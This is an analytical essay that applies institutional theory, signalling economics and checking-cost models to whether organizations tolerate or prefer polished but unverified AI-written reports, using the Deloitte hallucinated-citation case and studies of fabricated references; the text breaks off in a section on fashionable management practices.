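# Will organizations reward AI that produces legitimacy rather than accuracy?

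## What does institutional theory say about appearance and results?

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to produce. The report cited research papers that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a generative AI system. Chris Rudge, the university researcher who found the errors, told the Associated Press (2025) that the report's writers had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without reading it.

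Rudge's phrase fits an older argument in the sociology of organizations. Institutional theorists have held since the late 1970s that firms and public bodies often adopt a practice because the people around them expect it, whether or not it works. They gain legitimacy, which is the judgement by people who matter to an organization (funders, regulators, customers, courts, its own staff) that it acts properly and reasonably. A document can win its owner a good deal of legitimacy even if it is inaccurate, meaning that its claims are false or its sources don't exist or don't support them.

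Language models, the AI systems that produce text, can now write a document in minutes that looks like an expert's work. Some people suspect that organizations will reward that appearance over content that somebody has checked, but their claims may differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim is that organizations tolerate unchecked output, meaning AI-produced work that someone passes on before anyone has compared it with its sources or the facts. Haste alone can lead to this. A stronger claim is that organizations prefer such output, so that they would choose an impressive report over a verified one at a similar price, or skip a check they could easily make because of what it might reveal. The strongest claim is that, if enough organizations choose this way, they create a selection pressure, meaning that their repeated choices make one kind of output, tool or supplier more common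 than its rivals, and developers end up building AI systems that excel at seeming authoritative. A published report with invented sources is evidence of toleration at most. Showing a preference requires knowing what else the buyer could have had, and showing selection pressure requires tracing buyers' choices to what developers build.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The founding text, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), begins by separating an organization's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the chart of departments and positions, together with the goals and policies that are supposed to tie them together. The usual explanation for this structure, which goes back to Max Weber, was that it coordinates complicated work efficiently, so organizations that have it outcompete those that don't. But researchers kept finding staff who broke the rules,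 decisions that nobody carried out, and evaluations too vague to guide the work. If formal structure does not control the work, its efficiency cannot be the whole reason that all organizations have it.

Their alternative rests on what they call rationalized myths. A myth in this sense is a shared rule about what a proper organization has, and it need not be false. It presents a social purpose as a technical one and prescribes a means of pursuing it. It is also so widely accepted that individual organizations have little choice about following it. Personnel departments, safety programmes and standard accounting are all examples. A large employer without a safety programme looks negligent to its workers, its insurers and the courts, even before anyone has asked whether safety programmes prevent accidents.

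One of their examples closely resembles the AI case. They observe that firms hire economists and commission econometric analyses, and "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", the analyses help to justify the firm's plans to investors and customers. After a failure, managers can also cite them as proof that they proceeded prudently. Neither use depends on the equations being right. An AI-written market study or assurance report could serve its buyer in the same two ways, and a false footnote would do no harm to either use until somebody noticed it.

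The argument's third proposition is that organizations which build socially approved elements into their formal structure maximize their legitimacy and thereby increase their resources and their chances of survival. Lenders, donors and agencies are more willing to fund an organization that describes itself in the approved vocabulary, and they ask it fewer questions. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, a later review of the field, Tolbert and Zucker (1994) point out that this broke sharply with earlier research, most of which assumed that competition would weed out inefficient organizations. If legitimacy brings in resources by itself, an organization can survive for a long time while performing badly.

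But the approved elements get in the way of the work. They are too general to fit particular tasks, and they cost money without increasing output. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find none satisfactory. An organization that defies the rules loses support, while one that conforms rigidly and cuts itself off soon disappoints the people it deals with. Cynically admitting that the structure doesn't fit the work destroys the legitimacy it was meant to provide, and promising reform concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

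According to Proposition 4, organizations decouple instead, meaning they maintain a lasting gap between their formal rules or documents and what they do. The reason given is that close supervision in such an organization would not bring the work into line with the rules, because the rules don't suit the work. Supervision "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So hospitals, on this account, promise to treat patients, which they can always do, and avoid looking at cure rates.

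In Meyer and Rowan's account, a logic of confidence holds a decoupled organization together. People assume that others have done their work properly instead of inspecting it. They also overlook anomalies and save one another's face. Proposition 5 is that the more an organization's structure comes from myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith. Staff who have committed themselves to keeping up appearances also commit themselves to making things work in practice, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

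According to Proposition 6, institutionalized organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. Inspection suggests that somebody may not have acted competently and in good faith, and that suggestion damages the legitimacy the organization depends on. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments mostly accept credentials and categories at face value, since a settled relationship is more comfortable for them too. A client that commissions a report from a famous firm and never checks the footnotes is behaving as the proposition predicts.

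One difficulty in applying institutional theory to AI is that a client who doesn't check a report's references may simply be busy. Clients might skip the check because it takes too much work, or because it could undermine confidence in the report. These explanations predict different behavior once checking becomes easy. If the work was the obstacle, firms that produce reports should quickly adopt software that verifies every reference. If the concern was confidence, they will find reasons not to run available software on their own reports. Only the second pattern would count as a preference for legitimacy over accuracy.

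A gap between rule and practice can arise without anyone wanting it. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded locally, without coordination across the firm, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan. A company whose staff ignore its rule on verifying AI output may likewise be faking compliance or muddling through, and outsiders would see the same gap in either case.

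Tolbert and Zucker raise a more basic objection. By the usual definition, people take an institutionalized practice for granted as necessary and effective, so they should act on that belief. If insiders keep up a structure for show while working in some other way, they evidently doubt it, and it is odd to call it institutionalized. This objection splits the prediction about AI in two. In one version, managers sincerely believe that the polished report is sound and see no reason to check it. In the other, they don't believe it is sound but use it anyway for show. Evidence about errors would change only the first group's behaviour.

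### Output that can be tested

Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum according to how easily their output can be judged. At one end are organizations under strong output control, which means that buyers or managers can judge a product by testing it. "When output can be easily evaluated a market often develops," they write. Customers gain rights of inspection, and efficiency often decides who succeeds. At the other end are schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose methods vary and whose results are difficult to appraise. These succeed by conforming to what people expect of them. For example, customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells and discredit it in law, but it is much harder for them to do the same to a high school graduate.

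This distinction is the most useful part of the theory for predicting where people will check AI output. Software written by AI is closer to the car, because the person who needed it finds out whether it runs. A strategy paper or a review of a department's legal compliance is closer to the graduate, because it has no comparable test.

A single document can sit at both ends of the continuum. A reader can look up a citation in a minute or so, but it may never become clear whether the recommendation it supports was a good one, so an organization under pressure over errors can fix the footnotes and leave the reasoning unchanged. A product's place on the continuum can also change. "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) argues that American schools once gave specific training judged by strict criteria of efficiency, then moved towards vaguely defined services judged by certification. People who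 would rather not face a test can sometimes redefine the product so that no test applies. Conversely, a buyer who writes a testable requirement into a contract moves the product back towards the end where it is judged by results.

Meyer and Rowan also count technology among the things that can become myths. Generally accepted techniques make an organization look "appropriate, rational, and modern", whether or not they are efficient, and using them "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". This suggests that firms will adopt AI to avoid looking backward, but the same desire for legitimacy could also lead them to check its output. Meyer and Rowan include laws, and courts' definitions of negligence and prudence, among the forces that make myths binding. If judges, insurers and clients come to regard verification as part of the proper use of AI, a firm that skips it will be considered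 negligent. The theory predicts that organizations will conform to the expectations of the people whose approval they need. Concluding that organizations will be careless about truth requires evidence that those people are content with appearances.

The article takes no position on whether loosely coupled organizations are effective for society overall. It concedes that shielding work from tests of efficiency produces some ineffectiveness, but argues that binding people to act in good faith may serve long-run effectiveness better than closely controlling their daily tasks. This argument has some merit, since a hospital in which every doctor rechecked every colleague's work would treat few patients. But it depends on competent people informally making sure the work is done properly. When a model drafts the document and nobody reads it closely, that effort may be absent, and the case for good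 faith is weaker than it was in 1977.

### How proper practice spreads, and how it can fail

A wish for legitimacy explains why one organization would want a respectable procedure. It takes a further step to explain why thousands end up with the same one. DiMaggio and Powell (1983, with a reprint in 2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, asked what makes organizations so similar, and answered that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main engine of bureaucratization. DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three sources of imitation:

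- Coercive pressure stems from political influence and the problem of legitimacy. A public agency that makes every supplier file an AI policy will receive a great many AI policies.
- Mimetic pressure is a standard response to uncertainty. While nobody is sure what good use of AI looks like, copying a respected competitor is easy to defend.
- Normative pressure comes with professionalization, as people who share a training carry the same idea of proper work from one employer to the next.

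None of these pressures inherently works against accuracy. If lawyers or auditors learn in training that citing an unread source is misconduct, normative pressure will spread checking. Mimetic pressure is the least likely of the three to do so, because organizations copy what they can see. They can read a competitor's published AI policy but can't see how many hours its staff spend on verification.

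Even if a good practice spreads, it can fail in two ways, which Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In policy–practice decoupling, the more familiar kind, an organization has a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential of the two, because growing demands for accountability make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out.

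Suppose an organization requires a human to review every AI-drafted document. Under policy–practice decoupling, nobody does the review. Under means–ends decoupling, a manager reads each document, finds it clear and well organized, and signs the form without checking any sources. An auditor who compared conduct with the rule would find full compliance in the second case, even though the documents still contained invented references. Bromley and Powell expect organizations that monitor such opaque activities to become more complex internally, to reform constantly, and often to divert resources from their core goals. Stricter documentation rules for AI may therefore shift organizations from policy–practice to means–ends decoupling without making their documents more accurate.

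This section applies a theory of departments and procedures to AI, and little earlier work does the same. In *New institutional theory and AI*, Rudko, Bashirpour Bonab and colleagues (2024) surveyed business and management research and called the literature applying the theory to AI "almost non-existent".

### Why fluent text can be false

The theory matters here partly because badly sourced text from a language model usually looks good. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text, until it can produce new text with the same patterns. Spelling, grammar, the tone of an audit report and the layout of a footnote recur constantly, so the model gets them right. Many facts, however, follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example, since nothing in a person's name predicts the date and there are 364 wrong dates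 for every right one. The paper's proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements would also be able to sort them, so wherever sorting is hard, the model must make errors in writing too. Roughly, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting errors. The paper also derives a bound for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, one should expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors.

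That result describes the model after the first stage of training. Developers can later train it to say "I don't know", and giving it access to a search engine also helps. But Kalai and colleagues note that most of the tests developers use to compare models still give no credit for that answer.

A bibliographic reference has a very regular form and arbitrary content, so it is easy to fake by accident. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects the early measurements. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had entirely fabricated 55% of the citations it produced, and GPT-4 18%. Both models are long out of date. The early studies also found that fabricated citations used the names of real journals and that they included hyperlinks more often than genuine citations did (18% against 5%), so a reader who relied on these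 outward signs of care would have done worse than one who ignored them.

Scientific publishing gives the best measure of how many such references get past the people who could stop them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases and Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections of papers. Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up.

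Moderators and journals caught some hallucinated references. At arXiv, a large server for research papers, the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references got through. Journals caught a smaller share. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. They call science arguably the best case for detection because it has indexes, citation norms and layers of review, and they infer that less structured fields probably do worse.

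These figures are strong evidence that invented references are tolerated, but not that they are preferred, since the moderators' decisions, whatever prompted them, fell more heavily on papers that contained them. The figures also show a weakness in the continuum as it stands. Anyone could have checked those references, but few people did. A user has to deal with a program that crashes, whereas a false footnote doesn't inconvenience anyone who doesn't look it up. Output control therefore requires that someone has a reason to run the test, as well as that the test is possible.

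### Three candidate answers

One view is that organizations will reward AI that produces legitimacy rather than accuracy, because Propositions 3 to 6 still apply more or less unchanged. On this view, an organization gains support by having the document and risks that support by inspecting the document, so accuracy is rewarded only in the weeks after a scandal. Cheap checking tools would then make little difference.

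The opposite answer is that markets and legal liability punish error. Buyers who act on false analysis lose money, clients stop paying for work they cannot trust, and courts award damages. Tolbert and Zucker, themselves institutional theorists, give this view some support. They argue that adopting a structure poorly suited to an organization's main tasks is generally costly, and that a sensible organization looks at how a practice has worked for similar organizations before adopting it. If this view is right, the invented references of 2025 belong to a learning period, and suppliers who keep producing them should be losing business to those who don't.

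The remaining answer is that it depends on whether the output can be tested and whether anyone has reason to test it. Accuracy should then win in software and lose in documents that organizations produce mainly to have them. In consulting reports it should win only in part, with better references but no one examining the judgements based on them. This answer fits Meyer and Rowan best, since they proposed the continuum it relies on. It is also the easiest of the three to defend against contrary evidence, because after any failed prediction one can say that the output must have been hard to test. It therefore makes a real prediction only if someone classifies the outputs beforehand.

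## Why would an organization accept AI output it has not checked?

Whether anyone has a reason to check a document depends partly on why the organization wanted it. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March, two scholars of organizational decision-making, describe how organizations gather information after they have decided and request more while ignoring what they already have. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March write, in a passage quoted in Eight to Late's blog post about the paper, *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012). If documents existed only to inform decisions, an organization would collect what it needed, read it, decide, and stop collecting.

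Part of the explanation is that people can take in only so much information, and some of what they receive turns out to be irrelevant. Feldman and March also give organizational reasons. The people who gather information are often not the people who use it, so they may care more about volume than relevance. Decision-makers know that others will judge them with hindsight, so they collect material on every outcome a critic might raise. Firms record sales and working hours to watch for problems, and nobody looks at most of the records unless something goes wrong. People who favour a decision also supply information that supports it, and their rivals do the same for theirs, until persuasion becomes a "contest in (mostly unreliable) information".

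Feldman and March put most weight on a further reason, that information symbolizes proper decision-making. A manager who has commissioned a study looks competent, and the study reassures superiors whether or not it is valid. Eight to Late adds that more information brings more credibility if it is attractively presented. The unread econometric analyses that Meyer and Rowan describe reassure investors and customers in the same way. Meyer and Rowan also observe that organizations judge worth by outside standards, such as what professionals and consultants usually charge, so an expensive report can count as valuable before anyone reads it.

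An unread report can still have a practical use. A company that commissions a flood study hasn't wasted its money if the next decade is dry. How accurate unused information must be depends on why it was collected. A monitoring record has to be right when something goes wrong, and a file that a manager keeps to defend a decision against hindsight has to withstand hostile scrutiny. A report that serves only as a symbol just has to exist and look right. Feldman and March make an argument without counting reports, so it is unclear how many of an organization's reports are purely symbolic.

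### What the work of writing used to provide

Until recently, even a report that nobody would read needed somebody to write it. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) ask what institutions lose when text no longer needs a human writer. Writing can be evidence of effort or knowledge, as when a student's carefully tailored email shows a professor that the student has read her work. It can also make the writer think, which is one reason to require judges to explain their decisions in writing. And a text can get its status from how it was produced, as with a will, which has legal force only if somebody followed the right procedure in making it.

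AI supplies a text without the work that usually goes into producing it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this separation "decoupling," a term that elsewhere refers to a gap between an organization's rules and its conduct.

This separation matters for accuracy because people used to do some of the checking as they wrote. A safety officer who had to describe a warehouse in her own words would probably walk through it, and might notice that pallets were blocking the fire door. If a language model drafts the assessment from last year's version, the walk becomes an extra task that somebody has to schedule and pay for, and it can stop happening without anyone deciding to drop it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the same contrast in a mathematical model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI system. In that model, verification is unnecessary before AI, so only the worker's efficiency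 at the task matters. This assumption is too generous to human authors, who have always cited things they hadn't read, but the direction of the change seems right.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's best example for public bodies is "hard look" review, under which American courts require agencies to give detailed reasons for their regulations. The requirement has been justified on the grounds that drafting the reasons forces the agency to deliberate, and that a thorough record is expensive, so an agency that produces one must value the policy. Courts did not have to choose between these justifications while people wrote the records. With AI, an agency can produce a record without deliberating or spending much, and the record could still look thorough to a judge. A court might respond by asking how much political capital the agency had used on the regulation. That would again show whether the agency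 valued the policy, but it would not make the agency deliberate.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect this kind of partial repair to be common, because different people bear the losses at different times. Teachers, editors and employers notice at once when they can no longer infer anything from a text. They also doubt authors who did not use AI, since its availability alone weakens the evidence. The loss of thinking is slower and harder to see. Hospitals are adopting AI systems that write up patient visits. The records may be fine, but writing the notes also taught junior doctors to piece scattered facts together and commit to an assessment.

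They also expect some institutions to decide that they only ever wanted the finished text. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper AI wrote may decide to judge papers only on their contribution. This could help or hurt accuracy. The journal might test a paper's claims more strictly than before or accept whatever reads well, depending on how much work it takes to test them.

### How long polish can go on impressing readers

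If anyone can produce a polished report, readers ought to stop being impressed by polish. This reasoning comes from the economics of costly signals. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers can tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In his basic example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are each worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if *y*\* is above 1, because 2 − *y*\* is then less than 1. The more productive workers will get it if *y*\* is below 2, because 2 − *y*\*/2 is then more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and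 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly and confirms employers' belief that those who meet it are more productive.

Polish once worked somewhat like education in this example, because people who understood a subject could write a clear, well-organized report on it more easily than people who didn't. The signal depends on that difference in effort. If AI had cut the effort to a hundredth for both groups, readers could in principle have kept telling them apart by demanding a hundred times as much polish. Readers may do this with length for a while, making reports longer. But AI mostly removes the difference in effort. Someone who knows nothing about pension law can get the same clean prose as easily as someone who has practised pension law for twenty years, so no level of polish separates them.

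In Spence's account, employers hire people, see how they perform, revise their beliefs and make new offers, so their beliefs change only as fast as results come in. Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) starts from the premise that differences in ability may not be evident at hiring "or even soon thereafter".

Readers get the quickest feedback when they see hundreds of similar texts and soon meet the people who sent them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite reports from 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's public release, that employers are giving less weight to cover letters and more to interviews and work trials, that colleges are returning to oral examinations, and that at least one publication takes reporters' pitches only by phone. None of these reports measures how quickly polish lost its value, but they suggest that a few rounds of hiring or marking are enough.

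A client who buys reports learns much more slowly. If one report in ten contains a serious error and outsiders discover one in twenty of those errors, one report in 200 leads to an exposure. A client who commissions ten reports a year would then wait 20 years, on average, for the first exposure. Clients can learn sooner from news of other people's embarrassments, which is one reason the Deloitte case mattered to more than one Australian department.

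Two other things could delay the adjustment. A manager who no longer believes in polished reports may still commission them if she thinks her board does, and the board may think the same of the shareholders. Demand can then stay the same even though everyone is privately sceptical. Readers who stop trusting polish may also turn to another outward sign that AI does not make easier to display, such as the supplier's name or the size of the fee, instead of judging reports by their accuracy.

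### When a check is worth making

A small model helps to separate the reasons for not checking. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. A decision-maker has an AI-written report and can have somebody check it before it goes out. Checking pays if

*s · p · q · (H + d · L) > c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the report contains a serious error,
- *q* is the chance that a check would catch it,
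- *H* is the loss from acting on the error,
- *d* is the chance that outsiders find the error,
- *L* is the loss if they do,
- *s* is the decision-maker's own share of these losses, and
- *c* is the cost of checking.

Let *p* be 10%, *q* 90%, *d* 5%, *L* $500,000 and *c* $4,000. A check then has a 9% chance of finding a serious error (90% of 10%), and the expected loss from exposure is $25,000 for each error that goes out (5% of $500,000).

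If an organization files a report and never acts on it, *H* is zero. Suppose the owner of the business decides whether to check the report and bears the whole loss from any error. Checking is then worth 9% of $25,000, or $2,250, and the owner skips it. If the owner plans to act on the report and would lose $100,000 by acting on an error, checking is worth 9% of $125,000, or $11,250, and the owner does it. If an employee makes that second decision but would bear only a fifth of the losses, checking is worth $2,250 to the employee, who skips it.

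| Report | Value of the check to whoever decides | If a check costs $4,000 | If a check costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed and never used; the owner decides | $2,250 | Skip | Check |
| Used; the owner decides | $11,250 | Check | Check |
| Used; an employee with a fifth of the losses decides | $2,250 | Skip | Check |

Nobody in the table is careless or dishonest. The owner who files the report is right not to spend $4,000 on it, given what she herself stands to gain or lose. Feldman and March's symbolic documents fit this case, because the owner of a report that serves its purpose just by existing has little to lose except embarrassment. Their point that the people who gather information are different from those who use it corresponds to a low *s*.

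Skipping the check leaves the business as a whole $7,250 worse off. The employee skips it because they bear only a fifth of the losses but the whole cost of checking, perhaps by staying late. If the employer paid for four-fifths of that time, the check would cost the employee $800 and they would do it. So an employer can get output checked by setting aside time for it or by punishing errors, and setting aside time is probably easier.

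Cutting the cost of a check to $200 restores checking in all three situations without making anyone more conscientious. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, similarly argues that the cost of checking limits what such firms can use more than the frequency of error does. When a tool extracts figures from forms, a clerk can check each figure against the form much faster than they could extract it, so the tool pays for itself even if the clerk checks everything. Reviewing a judgement can take almost as long as making it, so there is little to gain from using a tool. The paper advises buyers to ask vendors whether the system can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced. It notes that almost every pilot project reports accuracy, but almost none reports these two things.

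### Why better AI may leave as many wrong reports

Suppose the AI system improves, so that 1% of its reports contain a serious error instead of 10%. A check is now worth $1,125 to the owner who intends to act on the report, but it costs $4,000, so she stops checking. Before the improvement, 10% of reports were wrong and checks caught nine-tenths of them, so 1% of reports went out with a serious error. Although the system now makes serious errors a tenth as often, 1% of reports still go out with one because nobody checks them.

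A smaller improvement in accuracy can lead to more wrong reports going out. With these numbers, the owner stops checking once the error rate falls below about 3.6%. At 3% she doesn't check, so 3% of reports go out wrong, three times as many as when the system was much less accurate and she checked its output. She still gains, because her expected cost per report falls from $5,250 ($4,000 for checking and $1,250 in losses from missed errors) to $3,750, all of it losses from errors. People outside the business who rely on its reports are worse off, and their losses aren't included in *H* or *L*.

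The yes-or-no choice exaggerates this somewhat, since people can usually check a little or a lot. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models workers who choose how long to check, finds a similar result. Past a certain threshold, and as long as workers judge the error rate correctly, the share of errors that escape does not fall when the AI system improves. For example, if each further hour of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, a worker stops when so few are left that another hour isn't worthwhile. That stopping point doesn't depend on how many errors there were at the start, so a better system lets the worker reach it sooner. Making output easier to verify, for instance by attaching sources or tests, leads workers to continue until fewer errors are left, so fewer escape.

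Real workers may not know how often the system is wrong, as the workers in that result do. According to *Counting the Bandages*, the loss from misjudging the error rate is proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*, where *m* is the true rate divided by the rate the worker believes. Believing that a system errs a tenth as often as it does gives a relative loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for believing that it errs ten times as often as it does. Trusting the system too much is worse because the errors that get through increase in proportion to the misjudgment, whereas trusting it too little only wastes some time on checking.

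Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. In another experiment it discusses, researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI system handled badly. Consultants who had the system finished faster than the control group but were wrong more often. Too much trust in the system would explain that result, but so would low stakes, since consultants don't risk losing a client in an experiment. Varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate would help separate the two explanations.

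A reader who doubts a report can also ignore it. If the report's buyer were its only reader, my formula would miss this option because it allows only a yes-or-no choice. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust an AI-written paper, verify it or ignore it. Verifying is the best choice only at middling levels of confidence, because a reader who is nearly sure the paper is right will trust it and one who is nearly sure it is wrong will ignore it. Suppose relying on a correct paper gains $10,000 and relying on a wrong one loses $10,000. If verification costs $4,000, it is the best choice for readers whose confidence is between 40% and 60%. At $5,000 no reader gains by verifying, and at $200 almost every reader does.

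The same model suggests that a popular quick check, seeing whether other documents agree, may be unreliable. Suppose that careful authors reach the right answer 80% of the time and that all the other papers repeat an AI system's answer. When the AI system is wrong, most papers will still be right as long as fewer than 37.5% of them are AI-written. Above that share, the majority is right only when the AI system is. With 30% of papers AI-written, most would still be right when the AI system is wrong, but if suspicious reviewers reject half of the careful papers that contradict it, only about 39% of the accepted papers are right. An organization that checks one AI-written report against five others may therefore have a much lower *q* than it supposes.

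### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes the decision-maker cares only about money, but most people also dislike passing on things that may be false. If the employee in the table disliked this as much as losing about $19,500, the check would go ahead at its original price. Professional pride has the same effect. A librarian may look up every reference because she sees it as part of her job, without considering *d*.

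The formula can account for repeated dealings with a larger *L*. The owner who files her report would check it if exposure cost her about $889,000 instead of $500,000, and losing a regular client could easily add that much to her loss. But she would lose the client only if somebody found the error, so the prospect of future business adds the least incentive to check documents that outsiders are least likely to examine.

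The formula also assumes that correcting an error costs nothing. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who detects an error has to redo the task from scratch. Replacing a bad footnote may take ten minutes, but if the report's main recommendation depended on the missing source, somebody may have to start again. Suppose this would cost the owner of the filed report $30,000. That is more than the $25,000 she expects to lose by leaving the error in, so she would not correct it even if a check found it, and even a free check would be of no use to her.

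In every case so far, the people who skip the check merely tolerate inaccuracy. The owner and the employee would both choose the accurate report if it cost the same as the inaccurate one, but they won't pay extra for it. To prefer unchecked output, they would need a reason to avoid checking itself. One possible reason, from Meyer and Rowan's theory, is that inspection suggests somebody may not have done their work. Another is that a manager who found an error and published anyway will look worse, if it comes out, than one who never checked.

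If these considerations add $5,000 to the cost of any check, the owner of the filed report will refuse one even if the software is free, because the check is worth only $2,250 to her. Such a refusal is evidence of preference only if one can rule out more ordinary reasons for not checking, such as that a correction would be expensive or that nobody has heard of the tool.

### How measurement turns toleration into preference

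An organization can also come to favour unchecked work because of what it measures, even if no one wants to avoid the truth. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider a worker who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to stop teaching whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and the ability to write well.

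In the mathematical version, the worker divides effort among tasks and gets more tired the more they do, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The worker puts more effort into a task until the pay for a little more only just makes up for the added tiredness. If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, a worker who does both must earn the same rate for both. The worker earns nothing extra for an unmeasured task. So if the employer pays anything extra for the measured task, the worker puts all of their effort into it and neglects the other.

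Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition applies this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and without attention to detail the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort to finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed price with no such bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward and will divide it as asked. Professional pride, which the checking formula leaves out, is one reason they might. People can still act on that pride under a fixed wage, but a strong bonus for something else can crowd it out.

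When the two tasks are not perfect substitutes, the right bonus for the measured task depends on *B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is its value on the unmeasured one. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. If working faster leaves less time for accuracy, *C*₁₂ is positive, so the bonus for speed should be smaller, and it can even be right to penalize speed. The bonus should be larger when doing one task makes the other easier, because *C*₁₂ is then negative. Writing by hand may have been a little like this, since someone who drafted a section from the sources had already done much of the work of verifying it.

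AI increases the reward for neglecting accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst used to produce one report a week, spending 32 hours writing it and eight hours checking it. Skipping the checks would have let the analyst produce a quarter more. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, the same analyst can produce four checked reports a week or 20 unchecked ones. A manager who counts reports will now see careless staff produce five times as many as careful staff. If promotion depends on that count, the careless staff will be running the department in a few years.

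Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that, to prevent this, sensible employers will weaken the incentive for what they can measure, and they point to evidence that many do. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. Studies of the electronics industry found that where individual performance was hard to measure, firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents on commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest this as a reason why a newspaper might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. But not every employer gets the incentives right, and they mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

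An employer that keeps rewarding speed and polish without measuring accuracy will choose an impressive report over a verified one, even at the same price. The effect is the same as if it preferred polish to accuracy, although its managers might choose differently if they could see which report was right. Giving them a usable measure of accuracy would test this. If promotions and bonuses still rewarded speed and polish afterward, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of information.

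Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design suggests, as a remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. One person would draft with AI and could earn a bonus for speed, while another would check the drafts for a fixed salary. But every report the checker holds back lowers the number the department completes, so a manager whose bonus depends on that number has a reason to overrule the checker.

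## Do firms adopt AI for appearance?

If Meyer and Rowan are right that looking modern brings legitimacy, managers have a reason to buy AI, announce it and urge their staff to use it before they know whether it helps. Long before language models, researchers tested whether looking modern benefits firms by studying practices that were fashionable at the time.

### What fashionable practices earned before AI

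In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied what 100 of the largest American industrial companies gained from quality programmes, self-managed teams and employee empowerment, which were fashionable management techniques in the early 1990s. They counted press articles that mentioned a company together with one of these techniques, and adjusted the count for the company's size or its total press coverage. They also used earlier interviews in which a former examiner for a national quality award had judged 36 of the 100 companies to be making serious efforts at "total quality management".

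Companies linked with the techniques did not have better financial results. Those with more of their 1994 coverage devoted to the techniques had lower returns the next year, and Staw and Epstein detected no effect in either direction over three to five years. Yet the executives, directors and financial analysts in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey admired these companies more and rated them as more innovative and better managed, even after Staw and Epstein adjusted for size and financial performance. Companies that had carried out total quality management gained about 0.35 points of reputation between 1991 and 1995 compared with those that hadn't, or two-fifths of a standard deviation. Press coverage raised a company's reputation further, whether or not it had carried out the programme. Chief executives of companies linked with the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, but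 not more stock options or other long-term pay.

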